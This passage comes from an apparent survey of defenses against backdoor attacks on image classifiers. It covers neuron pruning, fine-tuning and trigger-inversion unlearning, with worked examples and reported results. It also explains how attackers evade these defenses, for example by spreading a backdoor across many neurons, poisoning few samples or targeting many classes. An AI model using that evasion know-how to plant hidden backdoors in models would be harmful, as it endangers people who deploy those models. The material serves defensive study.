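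In the example, if the neuron's mask is set to zero, the same 40% changes give 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 = −0.28, and the neuron stays inactive. The normal task never used this neuron, so removing it does not worsen the first term of the objective. A neuron that recognises wings may also be sensitive to these changes, but removing it would raise the loss on clean pictures, so its mask tends to stay high. After the optimisation, ANP removes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2. In networks with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, the rescaling would cancel a change to the weights, so ANP changes the scale and shift of the normalisation instead.

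ANP has few parameters to learn because it works on neurons rather than individual weights. The ResNet-18 network in the main tests has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, ANP reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while average clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-Pruning with the same images left an average attack success rate of 21.3%. Against the Blended attack, ANP removed 233 neurons, just under 5% of the total.

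The inner maximisation was essential. When Wu and Wang left it out, no mask came close to zero. Removing the 5% of neurons with the lowest masks still stopped the backdoor, but these included useful neurons as well as harmful ones, and accuracy soon fell.

Searching more thoroughly for damaging changes can make ANP less effective. With $\epsilon=0.4$, one optimisation step for the inner problem reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.46%, while ten steps left it at 31.34%, even though ANP then removed more neurons. Wu and Wang attribute this to large, carefully chosen changes making many ordinary neurons look suspicious too. Clean networks also contain sensitive neurons, though fewer or less sensitive ones, so the criterion separates backdoor neurons from ordinary ones by degree.

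### Channels that can amplify a small change

ANP measures how strongly the network's output reacts to a change in a neuron. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead considers how strongly a neuron reacts to a change in the image. A trigger changes the image only slightly but completely changes the network's answer, so some part of the network must amplify it. The paper's method, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), looks for that amplification in the weights and needs no data, clean or poisoned.

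The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is the smallest $L$ for which $\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le L\|x-x'\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. It is the most that the function can magnify a change in its input. Computing it exactly for a deep network is hard, but there is a simple upper bound for channel $k$ of layer $l$:

$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}}\;\le\;\|w_k^{(l)}\|\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big).$$

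The function $F_k^{(l)}$ maps the picture to that channel, and $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the channel's weights. The largest singular value $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that layer $i$ can stretch any vector. The formula needs no term for ReLU because ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs.

All channels in a layer have the same earlier layers and therefore the same product. To compare them, the defender needs only each channel's own factor. For a convolutional filter, Zheng and colleagues arrange the weights as a matrix $W_k$ and use its largest singular value $\sigma(W_k)$. They then remove every channel for which

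$$\sigma(W_k)>\mu+u\,s,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. They set $u$ to 3 on CIFAR-10 and to 5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

In a toy layer with 16 channels, eight have the value 0.9, seven have 1.1, and one has 3.0. If the earlier layers can amplify a change at most fourfold, a trigger that changes the image by 1 can change any of the first fifteen channels by at most 4.4 and the last one by up to 12. The mean is 1.12 and the standard deviation is 0.50, so the threshold for $u=3$ is about 2.60. CLP removes the channel at 3.0 and keeps the other fifteen.

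If one of the channels at 0.9 also changes to 3.0, the mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.67. The threshold then moves to 3.25, and CLP removes neither suspicious channel. Making their values larger would not help CLP detect them, because the threshold would rise too. In any set of numbers, at most a share $1/(1+u^2)$ can lie $u$ standard deviations or more above the mean. For $u=3$ that share is a tenth, and two channels out of 16 exceed it. In a layer of ten or fewer channels, CLP with $u=3$ cannot remove anything. Real layers often have hundreds of channels, so a handful of backdoor channels would stand out. An attacker could still evade the test by spreading the amplification over more than a tenth of a layer.

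In Zheng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, CLP reduced the average success rate of seven attacks from 98.7% to 2.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, average success fell from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy from 63.4% to 62.4%. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Because CLP uses no images, it suits a buyer who has none, and an attacker cannot mislead it by poisoning the reserve set.

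Because CLP uses no data, the defender has little basis for choosing $u$. Values between 3 and 4 worked for most of the architectures tested, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. A defender who doesn't have the trigger cannot measure attack success to see which setting works. Accuracy on clean images would show when CLP has removed too much, but measuring it requires clean images, which CLP otherwise does not need.

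### What remains when the normal task is gone

The confusion training of Qi and colleagues, described in the last section, finds poisoned samples by making a network forget its normal task. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, apply a similar idea to neurons. Most of them also worked on Anti-Backdoor Learning, which unlearns poisoned samples by gradient ascent. Here the defender has no poisoned samples and unlearns clean ones:

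1. Train the network to raise its loss on the clean reserve set, changing all the weights, until its accuracy is close to random guessing.
2. Freeze the damaged weights $\hat\theta$ and give each filter a mask that starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Train only the masks to lower the loss on the same pictures.
3. Return to the original weights and remove the filters with the lowest masks, as many as clean accuracy allows.

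The second step solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where the average is over the clean pictures $x$ and their labels $y$.

Step 1 mainly damages the parts of the network used to classify clean pictures and leaves the backdoor largely intact. The damaged network tends to assign all clean pictures to the attacker's target class, so the defender can also identify that class.

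Unlike step 1, step 2 deliberately trains only one number per filter, so that training cannot undo step 1. Retraining all the weights could undo it and would reveal nothing. Li and colleagues think that the network then reuses its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features, and that this drives those neurons' masks towards zero. A simpler explanation is also possible. The masks start at their maximum, so training can only turn filters down, and when nearly every picture is classified as "bird", turning down the filters that push towards "bird" would help most.

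Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) used 500 clean images on CIFAR-10. In one BadNets network, removing 41 neurons cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.20% without a significant loss of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues report that RNP outperformed ANP against nine of 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and all five on a subset of ImageNet. ANP did badly against attacks that tamper with the training procedure to shape the network's internal features. Li and colleagues suggest that the backdoor neurons in those networks are deeply intertwined with the normal features, and that changing neurons slightly does not expose them.

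### Measuring a neuron's response to the trigger

All four criteria are substitutes for something the defender cannot measure. Zheng and colleagues call it the trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(x')\big\|_2 ,$$

where $x'$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added. Researchers who planted the backdoor can compute it and use it as an answer key. In a BadNets network, Zheng and colleagues found that a few channels had an extremely high TAC and that most of these also had an unusually high Lipschitz bound.

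Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the TAC without the trigger, in the last layer before the classification. For each class $k$, they look for the shortest vector $s_k$ that moves every clean picture into that class when added to its representation:

$$s_k=\arg\min_{s}\tfrac12\|s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top\big(f(x_i)+s\big)\ge 0\ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j\ne k .$$

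As before, $f(x_i)$ is the representation of picture $x_i$, and $w_j$ is the weight vector of class $j$ in the final layer. With 2,500 clean pictures and ten classes, each $k$ has 22,500 conditions. But $s$ is the same for every picture, so only the picture hardest to move matters for each class $j$. This leaves nine conditions, and a standard solver finds the exact optimum.

The target class should need an unusually short vector, because training on triggered pictures from all the other classes moves its boundary closer to them. Iwahana and colleagues compare the lengths of the ten vectors and flag a class if its vector is more than two standard deviations shorter than the mean. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the target class's vector was between 2.35 and 2.92 standard deviations below the mean, while the shortest vector in a clean network was 1.48 below. The method assumes a single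 target class.

Iwahana and colleagues justify the estimate partly by arguing that a faint trigger must cause a small change in the representation. This argument is weak, because CLP relies on the opposite premise, that the network amplifies faint triggers. Their measurement is better evidence, since the estimated vector for the target class correlated strongly with the true TAC.

Even so, pruning with this estimate did not work well. Removing the neurons with the largest estimated changes left an average attack success rate of 46.0% across six attacks on CIFAR-10, with 90.7% clean accuracy. Fine-tuning the pruned network restored clean accuracy to 93.5% but left average attack success at 47.9%, and the success rate of the BadNets attack, which pruning had reduced to 37.7%, returned to 100%. A better approach was to keep all the neurons and fine-tune the network to classify pictures correctly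 even with the estimated vector added to their representations. This reduced average attack success from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%.

This result counts against a strict version of the localization assumption, at least in the last layer. The optimal vector is a weighted sum of the differences $w_k-w_j$, so it generally has a component along every neuron. Deleting neurons removes only part of a backdoor when it follows a single direction in representation space that is spread across many neurons.

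### The same methods under other conditions

Iwahana and colleagues also ran the four pruning methods themselves, on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. Fine-Pruning, ANP and RNP each received 2,500 clean images, five times as many as in the original tests of ANP and RNP. The table gives attack success rates after each defense. Without a defense, every attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. In this test, BadNets and Trojan both used a sunflower image as the trigger. IAB generates a different trigger for each image, and LIRA learns a nearly invisible one.

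| Attack | Fine-Pruning | CLP | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 33.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| Trojan | 2.1% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Blended | 14.0% | 30.5% | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| WaNet | 0.8% | 100.0% | 1.5% | 87.8% |
| IAB | 0.3% | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| LIRA | 0.2% | 3.9% | 99.9% | 91.0% |
| Average attack success | 19.6% | 29.3% | 49.3% | 62.7% |
| Average clean accuracy (93.7% before) | 93.5% | 75.7% | 89.9% | 93.6% |

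These results are far worse than the original ones. After ANP, the Blended attack succeeded 0.46% of the time in Wu and Wang's test and 91.1% of the time here. CLP removed at most a tenth of each layer, yet it reduced the WaNet network's clean accuracy to 10.2%, about what random guessing would give. The attack success rate was 100%, so the network put every triggered picture in the target class, and it probably did the same with nearly all the clean ones.

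Differences in settings explain part of the gap. For Fine-Pruning, Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed 20% of neurons, while the backdoors in the original experiments persisted until at least 68% of the layer was pruned. The good results in that column may therefore come more from the 50 passes of fine-tuning that followed than from the pruning. For RNP, they used a fixed threshold, whereas Li and colleagues prune as far as clean accuracy allows. Iwahana and colleagues were also introducing a competing method, so they had less reason to tune the older ones carefully.

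But a real defender would have the same difficulty with tuning. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a network of their own and choose the settings that remove it. They found that good settings for one attack also suited the others they tried. That finding looks optimistic given the results in the table, where the settings that let ANP nearly eliminate BadNets barely weakened three other attacks.

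The ranking also depends on the dataset. On a set of German traffic signs, RNP had the lowest average attack success of the four methods, at 14.5%, and Fine-Pruning had the highest, at 65.4%. On Tiny-ImageNet, CLP reduced average attack success to 1.8%, but average accuracy fell from 62.2% to 52.6%.

Finding high-TAC neurons did not guarantee success either. The neurons RNP pruned in the last layer overlapped well with the true high-TAC neurons on CIFAR-10 and poorly on Tiny-ImageNet. Yet attack success after pruning was 62.7% on CIFAR-10 and only 11.2% on Tiny-ImageNet. RNP also prunes other layers, so the last-layer overlap describes only some of the neurons it removes.

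### Backdoors that share neurons or spread out

Liu and colleagues' decoy attack forced a backdoor to share neurons with the normal task, but the attacker had to control training. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) report that poisoned data alone can do this. They studied spiking neural networks, whose neurons send brief pulses over time, using recordings from cameras that register each change in brightness as a separate event. Their trigger changes only the timing of the events, for instance by squeezing a recording into a short burst. The attack is clean-label because it alters only recordings that already belong to the target class.

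Riaño and colleagues ranked the neurons in the last hidden layer by how often they fired on 2,000 clean recordings, then removed them, starting with the least active, until accuracy had fallen by about four percentage points. In three of six combinations of dataset and network, the attack succeeded as often as before. The largest drop in attack success was 28 points, with a standard error of 27, so it may have been chance. They conclude that the network learns the trigger with neurons that also fire on clean recordings, and that there is no group of inactive neurons to remove.

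Correct labels cannot be the whole explanation. On ordinary image networks, ANP reduced the success rate of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack from 99.9% to 4.0%, and CLP reduced it from 100% to 2.8%. The attack was still harder to remove than most. It had the highest remaining success rate of the six attacks in the ANP tests, and CLP worked against it only within a narrow range of $u$. The degree of sharing seems to vary, and sharing may hurt a criterion based on idleness more than one based on sensitivity. Nobody has tried the sensitivity criteria on the spiking networks.

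The experiment also covered only the first half of Fine-Pruning. Riaño and colleagues expect that fine-tuning would restore accuracy without removing the backdoor. Liu and colleagues' speech results suggest otherwise, because the full method reduced a backdoor in shared neurons from 78% to zero. Clean training can change such neurons because clean inputs activate them.

An attacker can also avoid concentrating the backdoor in a few neurons. Xu and colleagues designed an attack, Grond, for someone who trains a model and hands it over. During training, the attacker repeatedly finds and prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to their inputs, much as CLP does. This keeps removing the neurons where the backdoor would be most prominent, so the network learns to spread it across many. Xu and colleagues found that Grond resisted all four pruning methods better than the 12 older attacks did,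 and that adding the same step to most of those attacks made them harder to remove.

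## Fine-tuning and unlearning: breaking the link between trigger and target

Pruning works best when a backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons. Fine-tuning does not depend on that, because it can adjust every weight. It is also the simplest repair, since the defender only continues the usual training on the clean reserve set. But the Fine-Pruning experiments showed that it often leaves the backdoor in place. Fixes for this either push the network away from its old weights or train it on an estimate of the trigger.

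### Why clean pictures change so little

Training changes a weight in proportion to its gradient. Let $a_j$ be the output of neuron $j$ just before the last layer, and $w_{kj}$ the weight that connects it to the score of class $k$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for one picture is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{kj}}=(p_k-y_k)\,a_j ,$$

where $p_k$ is the network's probability for class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If either factor is close to zero, the weight stays where it is. For a neuron that only the trigger activates, $a_j$ is zero on clean pictures, a problem that Fine-Pruning avoids by removing idle neurons first. The other factor is small too, because a fully trained network already gives most clean pictures the right label with a probability of, say, 99%, so $p_k-y_k$ is at most 0.01 in size. A marked plane with the label "plane"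 would make both factors large, but the defender has no marked planes.

In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a Blended backdoor on 2,500 clean images for 100 epochs. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. The weights in the last convolutional layer hardly moved, and the gradients were about as small for neurons unrelated to the trigger as for those that react to it. This suggests that the backdoor survives mainly because the network's error on clean images is small, not because the backdoor neurons are inactive.

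The share of the training set that is poisoned also matters. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, tried plain fine-tuning with 1,000 clean pictures against four attacks. It generally worked when the attacker had poisoned at least 10% of the training set and failed at lower rates. At 1% and 0.5%, the attacks still succeeded 74.4% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% before fine-tuning. Retraining only the last layer, which had worked even better at high rates, had no effect at these two.

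They explain this by latent separability. With a lot of poison, marked planes form their own group in representation space, which a new last layer can easily relabel. With little poison, they lie among the birds, so the last layer cannot relabel them without relabelling birds too. Poisoning few samples would then help an attacker against repair as well as detection. The evidence for this explanation is two-dimensional plots, and the 10% boundary is not firm, since the Blended attack that survived fine-tuning in Zhu and colleagues' test had a 10% poisoning rate. Min and colleagues also tried learning rates up to three times as high.

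### Pushing the network away from its old weights

*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same group as Anti-Backdoor Learning, repairs a poisoned network using two copies of it. It fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, in the ordinary way. It then trains the other, the student, to classify clean pictures correctly and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher does.

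To compare the two, they reduce each layer's output to an attention map. If $F_i$ is the activation map of channel $i$, the map is $A(F)=\sum_i |F_i|^2$, which shows where in the picture the layer responds most strongly. With $T$ for teacher, $S$ for student and $l$ for the layer, the student's loss is

$$\ell_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_{l}\left\|\frac{A(F_T^l)}{\|A(F_T^l)\|_2}-\frac{A(F_S^l)}{\|A(F_S^l)\|_2}\right\|_2 ,$$

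where $\ell_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The defender raises $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls too far.

With 2,500 clean pictures, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Plain fine-tuning reduced the success rate only to 37.4%, with almost the same clean accuracy. Surprisingly, the student ends up cleaner than its teacher, which still has part of the backdoor. Li and colleagues suggest that because the attention map adds up all the channels, it passes gradient to backdoor neurons even when clean pictures do not activate them. This cannot be true of a channel that outputs zero, since the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$, which is also zero. It could be true of channels that respond weakly. The student can also overfit to the teacher, so training has to stop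 after a few passes.

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that NAD still leaves a noticeable attack success rate and lowers accuracy. Their version also matches the relations between different kinds of attention map.

Zhu and colleagues address the small gradients directly. Their method, FT-SAM, uses sharpness-aware minimization, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss:

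$$\min_w\ \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon),\qquad T_w=\operatorname{diag}(|w_1|,\dots,|w_d|).$$

At each step, the method finds the small change $\epsilon$ to the weights that most increases the loss $L$ on clean pictures, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The network makes larger errors at the changed weights, so the gradient is larger too.

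The matrix $T_w$ aims this at the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues observed that neurons with a large trigger-activated change also tend to have large weights, and $T_w$ lets large weights change more. With $g$ the gradient of the loss, the worst change is approximately

$$\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{T_w^2\,g}{\|T_w\,g\|_2},$$

so if weights of 2.0 and 0.5 have the same gradient, the first changes 16 times as much as the second. Adversarial Neuron Pruning runs a similar search to decide which neurons to delete, whereas FT-SAM keeps them all and retrains them. With 2,500 clean pictures, it reduced the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 91.2% to 92.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with 5% of the training data, attack success fell from 89.6% to 1.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 56.4% to 52.2%.

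Min and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random ones, froze them, and trained the rest of the network on clean images. At the low poisoning rates where plain fine-tuning had failed, this cut attack success to 15.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.7% to 91.8%. When they let the random last layer train as well, clean accuracy was 93.6%, but attack success was 52.6%. The network seems to return easily to something like its old solution unless the last layer stays different from the original.

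Feature Shift Tuning enforces that difference without freezing the layer. It starts from random last-layer weights $w$ and solves

$$\min_{\theta,w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(w;\phi(\theta;x)),y\big)\big]+\alpha\langle w,w^{\text{old}}\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_2=\|w^{\text{old}}\|_2 ,$$

where $\phi(\theta;x)$ is the representation and $w^{\text{old}}$ contains the last layer's original weights. Since the lengths are equal, the inner product is $\|w^{\text{old}}\|_2^2$ times the cosine of the angle between old and new weights, and it is lowest when they point in opposite directions. Without the constraint, the term could fall without limit as $w$ grew. The rest of the network has to change its representations to suit the new last layer. Clean birds provide the examples to rebuild the link between bird features and the label "bird", but no example rebuilds the link from the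 mark.

With 1,000 clean pictures and ten passes over them, the method reduced attack success from 87.8% to 0.5% on average across 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. One of the attacks, an evasive one by Qi and colleagues that none of the four latent-separation detectors could stop, had its success rate fall from 83.0% to 1.4%. A defender with 1,000 trusted pictures may therefore be able to repair a model without finding the poisoned samples. A large pretrained network on Tiny-ImageNet lost more accuracy, 5.5 percentage points. The method also failed on a network whose classifier has several linear layers until Min and colleagues applied it to all of those layers.

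### Reconstructing the trigger

The missing marked planes can also be replaced with imitations. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, searches for a small pattern that sends pictures to a given class, and runs this search for every class in turn. For class $t$ it solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\Big(f\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\Big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

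The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for each pixel, and the mask $m$ sets how much that colour replaces the original, from 0 to 1. The sum of the mask, $\|m\|_1$, measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The first term favours patterns that produce the label $t$, and the second keeps them small.

Turning an arbitrary picture into a frog usually means overwriting a good part of it. If the network has a backdoor for "bird", a few pixels are enough. Neural Cleanse therefore looks for a class with an unusually small mask. Let $s_t$ be the mask size for class $t$ and $\tilde s$ the median of all the sizes. The anomaly index is

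$$I_t=\frac{|s_t-\tilde s|}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}},\qquad \text{MAD}=\operatorname{median}_t|s_t-\tilde s| ,$$

where the constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation for a bell curve. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the ten classes of CIFAR-10 have these mask sizes, in pixels:

| bird | frog | cat | plane | ship | car | deer | dog | horse | truck |
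|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 80 | 84 | 86 | 88 | 92 | 94 | 98 | 100 | 110 |

The median size is 90. The distances from it, in the same order, are 75, 10, 6, 4, 2, 2, 4, 8, 10 and 20, and their median is 7. The index divides each distance by $1.4826\times 7$, or about 10.4, so "bird" has an index of 7.2 and is the only class above 2. Using medians keeps the outlier from raising its own threshold, as outliers can in Channel Lipschitzness Pruning.

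The defender then adds the recovered pattern to some of the clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network. A picture of a plane with the pattern activates the backdoor neurons, and the network classifies it as a bird with high confidence, so both factors of the gradient are large. The pattern doesn't have to look like the real trigger, as long as it activates the same neurons.

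### Which triggers inversion misses

Neural Cleanse's index assumes that few classes are targets. If the attacker had targeted seven of the ten classes, with mask sizes of 12 to 18, and the other three masks were 88, 92 and 98, the median would be 16.5. The smallest mask would have an index of 1.0, and the only outliers would be the three clean classes. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, tested seven targets on CIFAR-10, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger. It also reduced the success of an all-to-all attack, which moves every class to the next one, only from 85.0% to 82.9%. On a German traffic-sign dataset, where seven targets were a minority of the 43 classes, attack success fell from 99.4% to 10.9%, but clean accuracy also fell from 97.2% to 68.7%.

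Triggers that cover the whole picture are another problem. The search can represent a Blended trigger exactly, with a mask equal to $\alpha$ everywhere, but on a CIFAR-10 picture with 1,024 pixels and $\alpha=0.2$, that mask has a size of about 205. This is larger than any mask in the example above, and a 3-by-3 patch has a size of only 9. The search might find a smaller pattern that also activates the backdoor, but only a very small one would make the class an outlier. No single mask and pattern can exactly reproduce a warp such as WaNet, because its pixel changes depend on the picture.

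Experiments do not fully support this reasoning. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, and Zhu and colleagues both ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture, a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean images. Before the defense, every attack succeeded at least 89% of the time. The table shows the attack success rates afterwards.

| Attack | Trigger | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
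|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Blended | Faint picture over the whole image | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| SIG | Faint stripes over the whole image | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Low-frequency | Smooth pattern over the whole image | 1.4% | 99.1% |
| IAB | A different pattern for each image | 0.8% | 99.0% |
| ISSBA | A different pattern for each image | 0.6% | 97.1% |
| WaNet | Warp | 7.5% | 98.9% |

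The two tests agree only on the patch and on two of the three patterns that cover the whole image. In six of the eight failures, the accuracy and attack success rate barely changed, so Neural Cleanse had probably found no outlier and did not modify the network. If a class lies near the outlier threshold, a small difference between two training runs can determine whether the method repairs the network or does nothing. On Tiny-ImageNet the tests also disagreed on the patch, which Neural Cleanse removed in one test and missed in the other.

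Some triggers do not correspond to any single pattern. A search for one pattern that works on pictures of every class will not find a source-specific trigger. This is consistent with the near-chance results of Neural Cleanse in the test by Tang and colleagues. A trigger is also hard to find this way if it is an everyday object that varies from picture to picture. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, described below, a backdoor triggered by face masks of several designs still succeeded 56.7% of the time after applying a version of the defense that relies on a reconstructed trigger.

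### Searching for the trigger while unlearning it

Zeng and colleagues drop the separate search for each class. They look for one pattern $\delta$ that does the most damage across all clean pictures, whatever wrong labels it produces, and train the network to resist it:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\ H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big).$$

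This resembles ordinary adversarial training, which protects a network against small malicious changes to its inputs, except that all the pictures share the same $\delta$, just as poisoned pictures would share a fixed trigger. The defender doesn't need to know which classes the attacker targets or how many there are.

The obvious procedure is to find the worst pattern, hold it fixed, update the network and repeat. In 20 runs of this, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically. Holding the pattern fixed ignores the fact that a change in the network also changes which pattern is worst. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern that the search returns, the full gradient is

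$$\nabla_\theta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big)+\big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^\top\nabla_\delta H\big(\delta(\theta),\theta\big),$$

where the first term holds $\delta$ fixed and the second accounts for its change. If the search reached a point where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero, the second term would vanish, but real searches stop earlier. The method, Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), therefore estimates it with

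$$\nabla\delta(\theta)=-\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}H ,$$

using a few rounds of an iterative solver in place of the matrix inverse. Strictly, this formula holds only where $\nabla_\delta H$ is zero and the second term is not needed, so close to such a point it is an approximation.

With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.6% to 10.5%, which Zeng and colleagues treat as roughly the level of random guessing among ten classes. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.3%. I-BAU also worked against attacks with many targets, but with a larger loss of accuracy. It reduced the success rate of the all-to-all attack to 10.5% with a loss of six points, and that of the seven-target attack to 13.0% with a loss of 8.5 points. I-BAU typically took 7 seconds to bring attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, while Neural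 Cleanse took 385 seconds. On the traffic signs, which have more than four times as many classes to search, I-BAU took 8 seconds and Neural Cleanse took 1,865.

A single shared pattern is a poor model of a trigger that differs for each picture, so Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU) lets the perturbation vary and uses the backdoored network to identify which perturbations matter. If a trigger makes the original network label a plane "bird" and still works after the repair, the repaired network must also label that picture "bird". Wei and colleagues therefore look for pictures that both networks misclassify in the same way, which they call shared adversarial examples. Other adversarial examples may reveal a weakness unrelated to this backdoor.

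SAU starts with two copies of the backdoored network and changes only one. For each clean picture it searches for a perturbation that fools both networks into similar predictions. If the original network gives the perturbed picture $\tilde x$ a wrong label $\tilde y$, the repaired one receives the loss

$$-\log\big(1-p_{\tilde y}(\tilde x;\theta)\big),$$

alongside the ordinary loss on clean pictures. This loss is 2.3 when the repaired network gives the old wrong label a probability of 90%, and 0.1 when the probability is 10%. It does not require the right answer, only a different one. After SAU, the Blended trigger produced the target class on 6.1% of pictures, but the network classified only 64.9% of the triggered pictures correctly.

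With 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, SAU reduced the attack success rates of BadNets, Blended, IAB, SIG and the low-frequency attack to between 1.3% and 6.1%, while lowering accuracy by at most three points. It failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet because it searched only for perturbations that change no pixel value by more than 0.2. WaNet's largest change averaged 0.172 on CIFAR-10 but 0.348 on Tiny-ImageNet. The proof that removing shared adversarial examples limits the backdoor assumes that the trigger lies within the search range, which the defender has to choose without knowing the trigger. The reduction also may not last. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that brief retraining with a few poisoned samples can reactivate the backdoor in models repaired by SAU.

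### Guarding the target class

Two recent methods require only the attacker's target class, and they make that class harder to reach from any direction. The first, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation* (Amula, Samavedam et al., 2025), computes the average representation $P_c$ of each class, called its prototype. The vector $V_c=P_t-P_c$ points from class $c$ towards the target class $t$. In the last convolutional layer, this vector closely matches the direction in which the real trigger moves image representations.

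The method fine-tunes the network with an extra loss, the cosine of the angle between $V_c$ and the gradient of $\|f(x)-P_c\|^2$. That gradient is $2(f(x)-P_c)$, so the loss is high when a picture differs from its class average in the direction of the target class. Lowering the loss turns these differences away from that direction. Because the method does not reconstruct a trigger, it suits trigger objects that vary in appearance. On a small face-recognition dataset, attack success fell from 86.2% to 5.0% for sunglasses, from 72.1% to 2.4% for a tattoo and from 99.7% to 3.3% for face masks. Clean accuracy also fell, by 22 points for sunglasses and six for face masks.

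The basic method uses Neural Cleanse to identify the target class. Amula and colleagues call it reliable for this purpose even when the pattern it recovers is wrong, but that is hard to reconcile with the tests in which Neural Cleanse found nothing. Another version treats each class as the target in turn, so it doesn't need to identify the target class first. It reduced the success rate of an all-to-all attack from 85.1% to 1.0%.

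Amula and colleagues also tested older methods on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned. Across six attacks, average attack success was 3.0% for their own method, 7.4% for I-BAU, 30.8% for FT-SAM and 34.5% for NAD. FT-SAM had the highest clean accuracy of the four, at 93.0%, compared with 87.6% for their method and 84.4% for I-BAU. FT-SAM and NAD did much worse here than in their original papers, which usually used higher poisoning rates. This fits the finding that a small amount of poison makes fine-tuning harder.

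The second method works on the class scores. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, published in 2026, find the target class much as Reconstructive Neuron Pruning does, from the label that the network favours after unlearning clean pictures. Writing $z_j$ for the score of class $j$ and $c$ for the target class, they add the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ z_c-\max_{j\ne c}z_j+m_1\big)$$

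for every clean picture that does not belong to $c$. With $m_1=3$, a plane that scores 6 for "plane" and 4 for "bird" has a loss of 1, and training continues until "bird" is at least 3 points behind. A trigger then has to raise the score for "bird" by more to change the label.

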